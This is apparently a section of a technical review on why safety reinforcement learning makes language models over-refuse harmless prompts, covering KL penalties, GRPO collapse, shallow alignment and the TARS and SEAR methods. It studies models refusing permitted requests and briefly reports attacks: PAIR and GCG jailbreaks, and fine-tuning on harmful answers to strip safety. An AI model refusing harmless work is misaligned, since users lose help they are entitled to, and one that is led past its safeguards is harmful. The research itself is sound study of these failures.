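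GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with forward KL to the reference model, KL(π_ref ‖ π), changes the target, but the new target may also be concentrated. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives each response y a probability of β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with rewards of 0.99, 0.93 and 0.1, refusals make up 92 percent of this target at β = 0.01 and 99 percent at β = 0.001. Safe answers still make up 0.8 percent at β = 0.001, whereas they practically vanish under the usual penalty.

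GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, until all good responses are equally likely. This could make over-refusal worse. In the example, if a developer treated refusals and safe answers as equally good, the correction would raise refusals from 29 to 50 percent, because refusals started out rarer.

Researchers can also use reverse KL to train refusal deliberately. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher by shifting a model's internal activations in a direction associated with refusal, which made it refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. A student model then wrote responses to 100 harmful prompts. Training minimized the reverse KL from the student to the teacher, counting only 50 tokens linked to refusal. The researchers chose reverse KL to steer the student toward "a single, explicit refusal mode".

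The average attack success rate across seven benchmarks fell from 2.87 to 0.91 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 4.59 to 1.48 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 3.75 to 3.54 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Qwen2.5-7B, a version trained with forward KL did worse on mathematics and coding, averaging 49.5 percent against 53.8 percent. Li and colleagues take this to confirm that mode-seeking suits refusal training, but the comparison measured general ability, not refusals. The teacher also already refused nearly everything, so the target was concentrated whichever divergence was used. None of the seven safety and five capability benchmarks measures over-refusal. However, the Qwen2.5 model's AlpacaEval score fell by only two points, and mass refusal would have lowered it much more.

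### A test against the guard-only run

In the Qwen team's guard-only experiment, a refusal and a safe answer both earned a reward of 1 if the guard passed them. Before training, WildGuard rated 64.7 percent of the non-thinking model's responses safe, and the model refused 12.9 percent of the time. If all of those refusals counted as safe, 51.8 percent of responses were safe answers. With equal rewards, the target would preserve the ratio of refusals to safe answers, so refusals would make up 12.9/64.7 of responses, or about 20 percent, but the trained model refused 96.6 percent of the time. For thinking mode, the same calculation predicts 11 percent, and the actual rate was 95.2 percent.

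These predictions are rough arithmetic from the published rates, not an analysis by the Qwen team, and they treat all prompts as one. On some prompts, refusals may have been the only safe responses. But if refusals and safe answers receive equal rewards, the target's share of safe answers is at least as large as the reference model's on every prompt, because the probability taken from harmful responses is divided between refusals and safe answers in proportion to their existing shares. The non-thinking model should therefore have kept at least 51.8 percent safe answers and given at most 48 percent refusals. With the stricter ratings from Qwen3-235B, the limit on refusals is 65 percent. Either refusals received higher rewards than safe answers during training, or the policy didn't reach its target.

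The guard used in training may well have been stricter than WildGuard, since it failed "Controversial" responses too. But if the policy could learn exactly which answers pass, the guard would have to fail about 99 percent of the answers WildGuard labeled safe for the target to reach 96.6 percent refusals. That's hard to believe, because the hybrid reward used the same guard and produced a model that mostly gave safe answers.

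A much smaller difference in score is enough if the policy can't predict which of its answers will fail. Refusals would then reach the observed rate if they scored about 4.7β higher on average than safe answers, which is 0.005 at β = 0.001 and 0.05 at β = 0.01. A guard that wrongly fails a few percent of safe answers could easily create that gap.

Limited training time is a weaker explanation. If the target was 20 percent and the run stopped early, the refusal rate should be between 12.9 and 20 percent. But if something else pushes the policy toward refusal, the penalty does little to prevent an overshoot. In the earlier example with equal rewards, a policy that always refuses scores only 1.25β below the best possible policy, a gap of 0.00125 at β = 0.001.

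### Collapse among equally rewarded responses

One possible cause is a feedback loop. An option that happens to be sampled more gets reinforced more, and then the policy samples it more often still. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that this loop can concentrate a policy on one option even when others are just as good. Their simplified policy chooses among several good options that earn a reward of 1 and a single bad option that earns 0, and each option has its own adjustable score. Without a KL penalty, and with sufficiently small training steps, the policy eventually settles on one good option with probability 1. This holds for a simplified form of GRPO and for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

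For GRPO, the result gives little indication of how long this takes. The proof bounds the size of updates only for groups with both good and bad outcomes. Such groups become rare as harmful responses disappear, so the rest of the collapse could be extremely slow.

A KL penalty changes the outcome. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with the penalty converges, the good options keep their starting proportions. This result agrees with the target distribution and is the reason to expect about 20 percent refusals in the guard-only run, although the proof doesn't cover GRPO.

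Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop with an equation. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j,

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. The equation assumes exact gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, a separate adjustable score for each outcome and a reward that depends only on the final outcome. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead because its probability multiplies its own update.

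The loop needs some outcome with a lower reward, which raises the advantage of the others. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the ratio wouldn't change. This qualifies Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. In safety training, harmful responses are the lower-reward outcome, and the loop slows down as they disappear.

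The equation favors whichever outcome starts more common, which in the earlier example is the safe answer. Starting from 20 percent refusals, 50 percent safe answers and 30 percent harmful ones, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, refusals fall to about 9 percent by the time harmful answers are down to 1 percent. But safe answers differ from one another much more than refusals do. If we count the safe answers as ten separate outcomes with 5 percent each, refusals are the most common good outcome and rise to about 52 percent instead.

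This might help explain why refusals overtake safe answers that are more common in total. The explanation is speculative, because a language model doesn't store a separate score for each response, and reinforcing one safe answer may make the others more likely too. Neither paper tested its theory on refusals. Dang and colleagues used mathematics problems, and Sinha and colleagues used grid tasks, reasoning puzzles and molecule design.

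Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds with KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But a KL penalty changes that objective, and they later describe the penalty as opposing the collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every option the reference model can produce. That probability can still be too small to matter in practice. In the example with unequal rewards, at β = 0.001, the target gives a safe answer less than once in 10²⁵ responses.

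### Learning shared across prompts

The target formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) studies the effect of this sharing when a model can either answer a factual question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses a set number of points, and abstaining earns 0. The paper proves that a policy with a separate adjustable probability for each question would, as β approaches zero, learn to answer exactly those questions where answering has a positive expected reward. A model with shared parameters can instead learn to abstain on hard questions and then abstain on easy ones too.

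They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of hard and easy questions on which answering everything would lose points overall, and tested it on 500 separate questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

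In a control, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. Abstaining on an easy question earned a constant 0 in both versions, so a constant score alone wasn't enough to cause the collapse. For the collapse to happen, the model also had to learn from questions on which abstaining earned more on average than answering.

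The KL penalty didn't reverse the collapse. If q is the share of refusals and v is the log-odds of refusing, which started at v₀ in the reference model, the penalty's gradient with respect to v is

β q(1 − q)(v − v₀)

The reward gradient contains the same factor, q(1 − q), so both gradients shrink as the refusal rate nears 100 percent. If a policy's refusal rate has risen from 20 percent to 99 percent and β = 0.001, the penalty's pull back toward answering is about 0.00006. The initial push toward refusal was 0.075 in the earlier example where refusals always passed and other responses passed 60 percent of the time.

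In the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model, the measured reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the control at the same step, and the gradient of the penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A single run of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and almost always abstained for roughly 6,000 steps, but then recovered. Che and colleagues also calculate that a forward KL penalty (which they call "reverse") would keep the share of answers above a small minimum, in line with the 0.8 percent in the example above.

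These results come from one family of models, and the researchers restricted the first token to either answering or refusing. Safety training could still work in a similar way. On many jailbreak prompts, most responses other than refusals are harmful, so refusing scores much higher. The policy can then start refusing other prompts for which it already had safe answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes the spread of refusals among toxic prompts during supervised training to the prompts' similarity.

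The most likely explanation for the guard-only run is this kind of sharing combined with a judge that scored safe answers slightly lower on average. Both depend on differences in average reward, not on how steady the scores are.

### KL settings in practice

Early work on language models adjusted β during training to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now mostly use a small fixed β, if they keep the penalty at all. *iGRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning, compared several values and chose zero to save computation. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for training on human feedback.

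A test of the penalty's effect on refusal would change only β and count refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. No safety study seems to have published this comparison, though one may exist in an appendix. The table lists β values from safety training and from two related experiments that tried more than one value. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tests ways of making bad outputs rarer. *Where to Look* (2026) trains models to move through a scene and stop at a target viewpoint.

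| Experiment | β | What it shows about refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main setting | 0.001 | Refusal rates at one value only |
| Lee and colleagues, two further Llama runs | 0.01, with half the learning rate | No refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard |
| Kim and Kumar | 0.001 | No comparison of values |
| *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* | 10; also 0.1 and 1 | Measures bad outputs, not refusals |
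| Che and colleagues, simulations of abstention | Values spanning a factor of 100 | Nearly the same collapse at every value |
| *Where to Look*, stopping in a navigation task | 0.05 and 0.01 | Stopping errors rose more at the lower value |

The β values aren't directly comparable across rows, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs*, for example, coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, although both would be very large for a reward between 0 and 1.

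*Where to Look* offers a loose parallel to refusal, because stopping ends an attempt much as a refusal ends a response. Its measure of stopping errors rose from 2.4 percent before reinforcement learning to 10.9 percent at β = 0.05 and 23.5 percent at β = 0.01, while success fell from 24.8 percent to 15.0 and 9.4 percent. The stronger penalty limited the damage, whereas β made almost no difference to the collapse in the simulations by Che and colleagues. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the simulations used coefficients too small to outweigh the reward.

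Even a well-chosen β penalizes useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β while training a model to write summaries and found that larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration. It argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. If the reference model rarely gives safe answers to a prompt, a penalty strong enough to hold back refusals will also hold back those answers.

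## Why a refusal takes only a few changed tokens

A policy can switch from answering to refusing by changing the first few words of its response, because the reference model will usually finish a refusal that has already begun. Making an answer more careful may take small changes throughout. The KL penalty adds up all these changes, so refusing can incur a smaller penalty, though the difference is tiny at the coefficients common in safety training.

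### The cost, token by token

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the divergence splits up by token:

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t, and E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. When the policy and the reference model would continue a text the same way, the remaining tokens add nothing.

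Suppose the reference model begins its response to a prompt with a refusal 5 percent of the time, and training raises this to 99 percent. If the two models agree on everything after the opening, the total cost is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.9

The penalty is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The policy incurs it once, whether the refusal is 10 tokens long or 300.

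Now suppose the policy instead learns to answer more carefully, and each of 200 tokens adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. The shift per token is small, about the same as raising one of two equally likely words from 50 to 66 percent, but it adds up to 10 nats over the whole answer. The table shows these divergences multiplied by two values of β, along with a third case in which the reference model already gives safe answers half the time.

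| Change from the reference model | KL | Penalty at β = 0.1 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from 5% to 99% | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.0029 |
| 200 tokens of a careful answer, 0.05 each | 10 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Safe answers from 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.0006 |

At β = 0.1, to make up for its larger KL penalty, the careful answer would have to score 0.71 higher than the refusal, which is most of the range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1. At β = 0.001, it would have to score only 0.0071 higher. A judge that wrongly fails one safe answer in a hundred creates a bigger gap than that, so the smaller KL penalty for refusing explains little of the drift at this coefficient, unless refusals and safe answers score almost exactly the same.

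Policies trained at β = 0.001 don't seem to keep the divergence anywhere near the minimum either. At the median divergence per token in the main setting of Lee and colleagues, the divergence over a 200-token response would add up to 54 to 80 nats, far more than a refusal opening adds.

How far training must shift the model depends on how rare the desired responses are under the reference model, as in the formula for the target distribution. The last row shows that the number of changed tokens doesn't determine the size of the shift. A shift of 10 nats corresponds to responses that make up roughly one in 22,000 of the reference model's outputs. Refusals require only a small shift when the reference model already refuses now and then, and safe answers require an even smaller one when it already gives them often.

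Rarity also slows learning, even without a KL penalty, as in the *CHASE* run, where refusals were scarce. An answer type that makes up one in 22,000 responses would appear only three or four times in a run of 76,800 rollouts. The policy could approach such answers gradually if the judge gave partial credit for partly careful ones, but a pass/fail judge gives none.

### Refusal openings in models without safety training

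This arithmetic depends on the reference model continuing a refusal unaided. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using the pretrained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, which had not yet had safety training. For each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, they started the response with a few words of refusal and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 judged the responses.

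| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions gave harmful responses 0 and 2.1 percent of the time with no opening supplied. So a five-word opening made a model without safety training about as safe as one with it on this test. Qi and colleagues point out that refusing and then giving no help is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already have learned in pretraining.

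They describe the result as a local optimum, meaning that training could reach the safety of an aligned model just by making refusal openings more likely. The experiment supplied the openings without any training, so it shows that this solution exists and scores well, but not that training finds it or stays there. The finished chat models fit the description. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". One Llama refusal ran to 325 tokens, so even a long refusal can require changing only a few tokens.

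Qi and colleagues then compared the next-token probabilities of each chat model with those of its pretrained version, using harmful answers that another model had written. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They concluded that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of those first tokens, and called the pattern shallow safety alignment.

That measurement differs from the KL penalty, which averages over the policy's own responses. Chat models rarely produce harmful answers like these, so the low divergence at later tokens mainly shows that training hardly changed how the models would continue such an answer once it had begun. The comparison also includes all the differences between a chat model and its pretrained version, not just those from reinforcement learning.

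Reinforcement learning is likely to leave those later tokens alone. Qi and colleagues note that once a policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever samples the beginning of a harmful answer, so the reward cannot penalize what would follow. The reward also cannot improve the later parts of safe answers that the policy no longer begins.

### Where the gradient falls

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for shallow alignment in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken. In the simplest case, a single token with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the token's own score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is 1 − p. This is 0.95 for a token at 5 percent but only 0.01 for one at 99 percent,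 so training has little effect on a token that the model already expects.

Their first proposition is that if a model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, small changes to its weights barely alter its probabilities at that position. The gradient is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is an assumed limit on how strongly the weights affect the token scores. The second proposition uses this to show that the early tokens supply most of the gradient at the start of both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A theorem extends the result to many steps, provided the steps are small enough in total to keep the later tokens' probabilities near their starting values.

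Both propositions assume that, past some point in a response, the starting model gives every next token a probability close to 1. To check this, Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing, and that it supports a weaker version of the assumption.

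The softer version makes the conclusion much weaker. At a probability of 0.5, the factor 1 − p is 0.5, about half its value for an opening at 5 percent. A long refusal also has far more later tokens than opening ones. Even under the strict assumption, the limit on the later tokens' combined gradient grows with their number, reaching about 29C for 200 tokens and ε = 0.01, which doesn't guarantee that the opening dominates.

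Lyu and colleagues did not measure gradients directly, but Qi and colleagues did while training in the opposite direction, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers. The gradients were much larger at the first few tokens, and six steps raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. This shows how quickly the opening of a model's response can change, though safety training may distribute its gradients differently.

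Suppose reinforcement learning gives every way of completing a refusal a score of 1. After the opening, the choice of the next token no longer affects the score. Making one wording more likely makes the others less likely, and over many samples these updates cancel. The expected reward gradient from every later token is therefore zero, even when the policy is not nearly certain which token comes next. The opening still matters because it separates refusals from responses that might fail. In an answer, a single dangerous detail halfway through can turn a pass into a fail, so the policy has something to learn at many positions.

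The cancellation holds only on average. In a group of eight, GRPO also reinforces whatever wording the sampled refusals happened to use.

GRPO can also favor short refusals because of how it handles length. The version in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a safety method for reasoning models, divides the reward term for each response by its number of tokens. If a 20-token refusal and a 200-token safe answer both pass with an advantage of +0.58, each token of the refusal gets a weight of 0.029 and each token of the answer 0.0029. At the first token, where the two responses start to differ, the push toward refusal is ten times as strong, even though the judge scored them equally. Implementations that average over all the tokens in a batch don't have this bias, and it disappears if refusals are as long as answers.

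### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it settles on a refusal, but a later decision doesn't necessarily require a larger shift from the original policy. If a single word of the reasoning determines the outcome, raising the probability of refusal at that word from 5 to 99 percent still adds 2.9 nats of KL divergence.

By a rough estimate, the rise in refusals in the Qwen team's guard-only runs required at least 1.8 nats in non-thinking mode and at least 2.4 in thinking mode. The thinking-mode figure is higher only because the model refused less often in that mode to begin with. At β = 0.001, the penalty in either mode could be as low as about 0.002.

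Sun and colleagues measured how far their trained model diverged from the original. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts. They take this as evidence that their training changed the model more deeply than shallow alignment does.

Their rewards encourage changes beyond the opening of a response. Besides penalizing harmful content, they score whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether it agrees with the final answer and whether the answer offers something useful. Supervised training before reinforcement learning had also taught the model to assess a request, refuse it and suggest an alternative, so some of the divergence probably arose at that stage.

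This deeper training still led to heavy over-refusal. When the training data included no harmless prompts that look harmful, the average false refusal rate on three benchmarks was 47.7 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for the original model. Adding such prompts and rewarding the model for answering them lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. A high divergence across the whole response therefore doesn't mean that a policy has learned to answer instead of refusing.

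In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, then write an explicit decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then reply. One version of the training used GRPO with β = 0.001 and rewarded decisions that matched the conversation's known label. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

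This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. Ma and colleagues scored the models on a fixed text, an ordinary reply that the original model wrote without being told to include an assessment or a decision. They took the decision's position on their graph from other responses, in which the models did write one. They also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning for this measurement, so it can't show how KL is distributed over a reasoning model's chain of thought.

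Their interventions are more informative. When they wrote REFUSE into the decision line of the untrained models, every reply was safe, much as in the experiment with refusal openings. In a separate run, they trained Llama only on the tokens up to the decision, not on the reply. This made the model more robust than training on the whole response did, with moderately more over-refusal and no loss of answer quality. Changes before the reply were therefore enough to affect the reply.

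Training on the whole response evidently changes more than the decision. When Ma and colleagues wrote COMPLY into the decision line, the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones, so the replies no longer depended on the decision alone. The reward for correct decisions also increased over-refusal on XSTest, from 8.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 14.8 to 26.4 percent for Qwen3, even though half of the training conversations were harmless and rewarded only COMPLY.

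## How refusals spread to harmless prompts

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it more likely to refuse a request for instructions to build a weapon also changes, at least slightly, how it responds to a question about sharpening kitchen knives. The model can therefore come to refuse harmless prompts even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

### Why refusals carry over

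"I can't help with that" fits any harmful prompt, so when training reinforces it on hundreds of them, the updates all favor the same few opening tokens. Safe answers that help the user have less in common. For example, a reply to someone who wants to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi might explain how to get a cheap connection of their own, but that explanation wouldn't answer a question about diet pills.

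A simplified model shows how the updates add up. Describe each prompt by a vector h of length 1, and let the log-odds of refusing it be w · h, where w stands for the shared weights. An update of size η on prompt a then changes the log-odds of refusing prompt b by

η (h_a · h_b)

The dot product measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts. It is 1 if the vectors are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common.

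Suppose the policy refuses every kind of prompt 5 percent of the time, and training makes one update on each of 100 harmful prompts, raising the log-odds of refusing that prompt by 0.05. A new harmful prompt with a similarity of 0.5 to each of them gains 2.5 in log-odds, which raises its refusal rate to 39 percent. The refusal rate rises to 19 percent for a borderline prompt with a similarity of 0.3, but stays near 5 percent for an arithmetic problem with a similarity of 0.01. A safe answer whose content is useful for only one prompt gains just 0.05 in log-odds.

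When refusing harmless training prompts lowers the reward, training on them makes refusal less likely, but mainly on prompts that resemble them. The table shows the example with 100 harmless prompts added, each with an update of −0.05. Ordinary instructions have a similarity of 0.05 to the borderline test prompt and 0.01 to the harmful one. Borderline training prompts have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

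| Training prompts | Refusals, new harmful prompt | Refusals, new borderline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 39% | 19% |
| 100 harmful, 100 ordinary | 38% | 16% |
| 100 harmful, 100 borderline | 13% | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why ordinary instructions may offer little protection against over-refusal. They also show a drawback of borderline prompts, which limit refusals of harmful prompts too unless the model learns to represent borderline and harmful prompts more differently.

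Experiments with supervised training are consistent with this explanation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, a request for a phishing email may involve writing to a bank's customers, which is harmless, but a model may learn to refuse any request that involves it. The paper links refusals of harmless test queries to their similarity to these triggers in the model's hidden states. When the researchers used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, as the harmless training data for Llama 2, refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply. Using harmless prompts built from the triggers instead kept refusals much lower and still improved safety.

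The model in *CHASE* likewise answered ordinary instructions but over-refused on XSTest. Its supervised stage also included Alpaca for balance, which may explain the gap.

Over-refusal also seems to concentrate on particular prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four responses from an 8-billion-parameter model to each of a set of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The model refused 17.5 percent of the time. If refusals had been equally likely on every prompt, it would have refused all four times on about 0.1 percent of prompts, but it did so on 9 percent. It presumably refused those prompts consistently because they resembled harmful ones.

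Che and colleagues directly measured the spread of abstention during reinforcement learning, and the Qwen runs by Lee and colleagues suggest that refusals spread in the same way.

Updates toward refusals may carry over to other prompts more than updates toward safe answers do, but this is still an inference. No published experiment seems to have compared the two. Safe answering must carry over to some extent, because a model trained with the Qwen team's hybrid reward answered safely on prompts it hadn't seen in training. Some habits, such as pointing out a risk and offering a legal alternative, evidently transfer.

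### TARS: what harmless prompts add

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw refusals spread in their early training runs and changed the prompts to stop it. Their method, TARS, teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers. They applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in three stages.

The first stage is light supervised training. The researchers collected 1,000 harmful prompts and had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write four responses to each, including its reasoning. After they removed responses with empty reasoning, about 3,600 examples remained. The examples didn't all have to be safe, since they were meant to give the model varied ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning could select from.

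In the second stage, the researchers assembled 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The harmful ones came from WildJailbreak, the Aegis safety dataset, and automated attacks on the first-stage model. The harmless ones were ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset and borderline prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench.

The third stage is GRPO with a different reward for each kind of prompt. On harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scores the final answer for several types of harm. If s is the highest of those scores, the reward is:

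- 1 if s is below 0.1
- 1 − s otherwise

On harmless prompts, including borderline ones, a general preference model sets the reward by rating how well the response completes the task. A response earns 0 on any prompt if its reasoning is not in the required format.

On harmful prompts, a refusal and a safe answer earn the same reward as long as both stay under the threshold. Kim and colleagues point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could also earn that reward by remarking that cocktails are sweet or by returning nothing.

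#### Harmful prompts only

When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly leveled off and responses became much shorter. The model defaulted to refusing, even when prompts were harmless or borderline. This is the most direct observation of the spread under reinforcement learning, because the training included no harmless prompts. It also suggests why the model learned to refuse rather than produce equally safe nonsense. The starting model already tended to refuse some prompts, but it would rarely have answered with a remark about sweet drinks.

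Kim and colleagues tried two remedies: adding harmless prompts with their own reward, and keeping the harmful prompts but scoring them with the preference model instead of the moderation classifier. Each remedy, and a combination of the two, led to similar trade-offs between safety and refusal. They chose to add harmless prompts because this gave them a wider range of trade-offs, including safer but less helpful models.

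#### The mix of prompts

They then trained models on prompt sets that were 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the models safer but increased refusals and shortened their reasoning. Mu and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with Rule Based Rewards.

Adding borderline prompts reduced refusals without reducing safety, and the improvement was visible in the models trained with 50 percent or more harmful prompts. The researchers measured refusals on XSTest, whose prompts differ from OR-Bench's, so the model had learned more than to recognize one dataset's style. This ablation is the closest reinforcement learning equivalent of the Alpaca comparison, and it supports the same conclusion.

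Kim and colleagues plot the trade-offs as curves, but they give exact safety figures for the model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They attacked it with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request, and GCG, which adds a string of characters optimized using the attacked model's weights. The table compares this model with one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses to the same prompts. The safety rates cover only responses in which the model finished its reasoning.

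| Attack | Reasoning finished, TARS | Reasoning finished, imitation | Safe, TARS | Safe, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 99.9% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 73.0% |
| GCG | 68.7% | 91.9% | 92.8% | 82.7% |

GCG disrupted the TARS model's reasoning more often, but even then 83.8 percent of its responses were safe, compared with 78.9 percent for the imitation model.

The length of the model's responses suggests that it did more than refuse. On Sorry-Bench, a set of potentially harmful requests, its answers averaged 165 tokens for hate speech requests and 609 for requests that call for a professional's advice. Its reasoning was also longer for the second group, at 457 tokens compared with 290.

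The researchers also argue that TARS makes the model's representations of harmful and borderline prompts more distinct, which in the simplified model would limit the spread of refusals. They reduced the representations of GCG attacks and XSTest's safe prompts to two dimensions and found the widest gap between the two groups in the TARS model. This is weak evidence, because the reduction can distort distances. The attacks also differed for each model, and their odd character strings make them easy to tell from ordinary questions.

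### SEAR: when one objective outlasts another

In the follow-up to TARS, Kim and Kumar looked in the model's reasoning for the cause of the remaining over-refusal. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters. The reasoning was rarely harmful, but when it was, the answer tended to be harmful too. They concluded that such models often use reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision they would have made anyway. They argue that a model can't tell whether a borderline prompt calls for a refusal if it never considers what a harmful reading of the prompt would involve.

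Their method, SEAR, therefore rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe answer afterward. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are:

- reasoning: the moderation classifier's highest harm score for the reasoning, capped at 0.3
- answer: 1 minus the highest harm score for the answer

Training began with the model from TARS's first stage and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. About a tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, and the rest were ordinary instructions.

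#### The first two attempts

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. The answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, well beyond what the researchers considered useful. Harmful reasoning then appeared on harmless prompts too, and the answers to those prompts scored lower.

The GRPO formula helps explain why the reasoning scores came to dominate training. If all eight answers in a group earn 1, that part of the reward cancels out and only differences in the reasoning scores affect the update. Normalization then magnifies even small differences.

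Shared weights are a simpler explanation for over-refusal on harmless prompts than the KL penalty, which Kim and Kumar blame. They observed harmful reasoning spreading from one kind of prompt to the other, as shared weights would allow. In their account, both kinds of prompt share one KL budget, so continued change on harmful prompts worsens over-refusal on harmless ones. But the penalty is added up prompt by prompt, with no fixed limit, so moving further from the reference model on harmful prompts doesn't increase the penalty for moving on harmless ones. The penalty was also weak in these experiments, with β at 0.001.

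Refusals may not explain all of the drop in scores on harmless prompts. The reward on these prompts also measures helpfulness, so answers that complied but were worse would have lowered it too.

Next, the researchers excluded responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, so that the reasoning reward alone couldn't keep driving training. This overcorrected, and the reasoning became less harmful as training went on. In the starting model, safe reasoning and safe answers usually occurred together, so a single reward for the whole response made both safer.

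#### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

The final version scores a response's reasoning and answer separately. GRPO computes one mean and standard deviation for the eight reasoning scores and another for the eight answer scores, so each response gets one advantage for its reasoning tokens and one for its answer tokens. Harmful reasoning that leads to a safe answer can then earn credit for both, and a harmful answer no longer makes the reasoning before it less likely.

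Kim and Kumar also kept a form of the filter, updating the model only on responses whose answer advantage wasn't zero. A group with eight equally safe answers therefore contributed nothing, even if its reasoning scores differed, so the reasoning reward stopped driving training once the answers were safe. With this version, the reasoning became more harmful but leveled off, while the answers stayed safe.

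For the final comparison, the researchers trained each version four times and averaged the weights of the four models. They combined safety and compliance into one score:

√( (s² + c²) / 2 )

Here s is the share of PAIR and GCG attacks that failed, and c is the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse, averaged over XSTest and two other over-refusal benchmarks.

| Model | Combined score |
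|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Summed rewards for the whole response | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
| Answer reward only (a reproduction of TARS, 1.5 billion parameters) | 0.892 |

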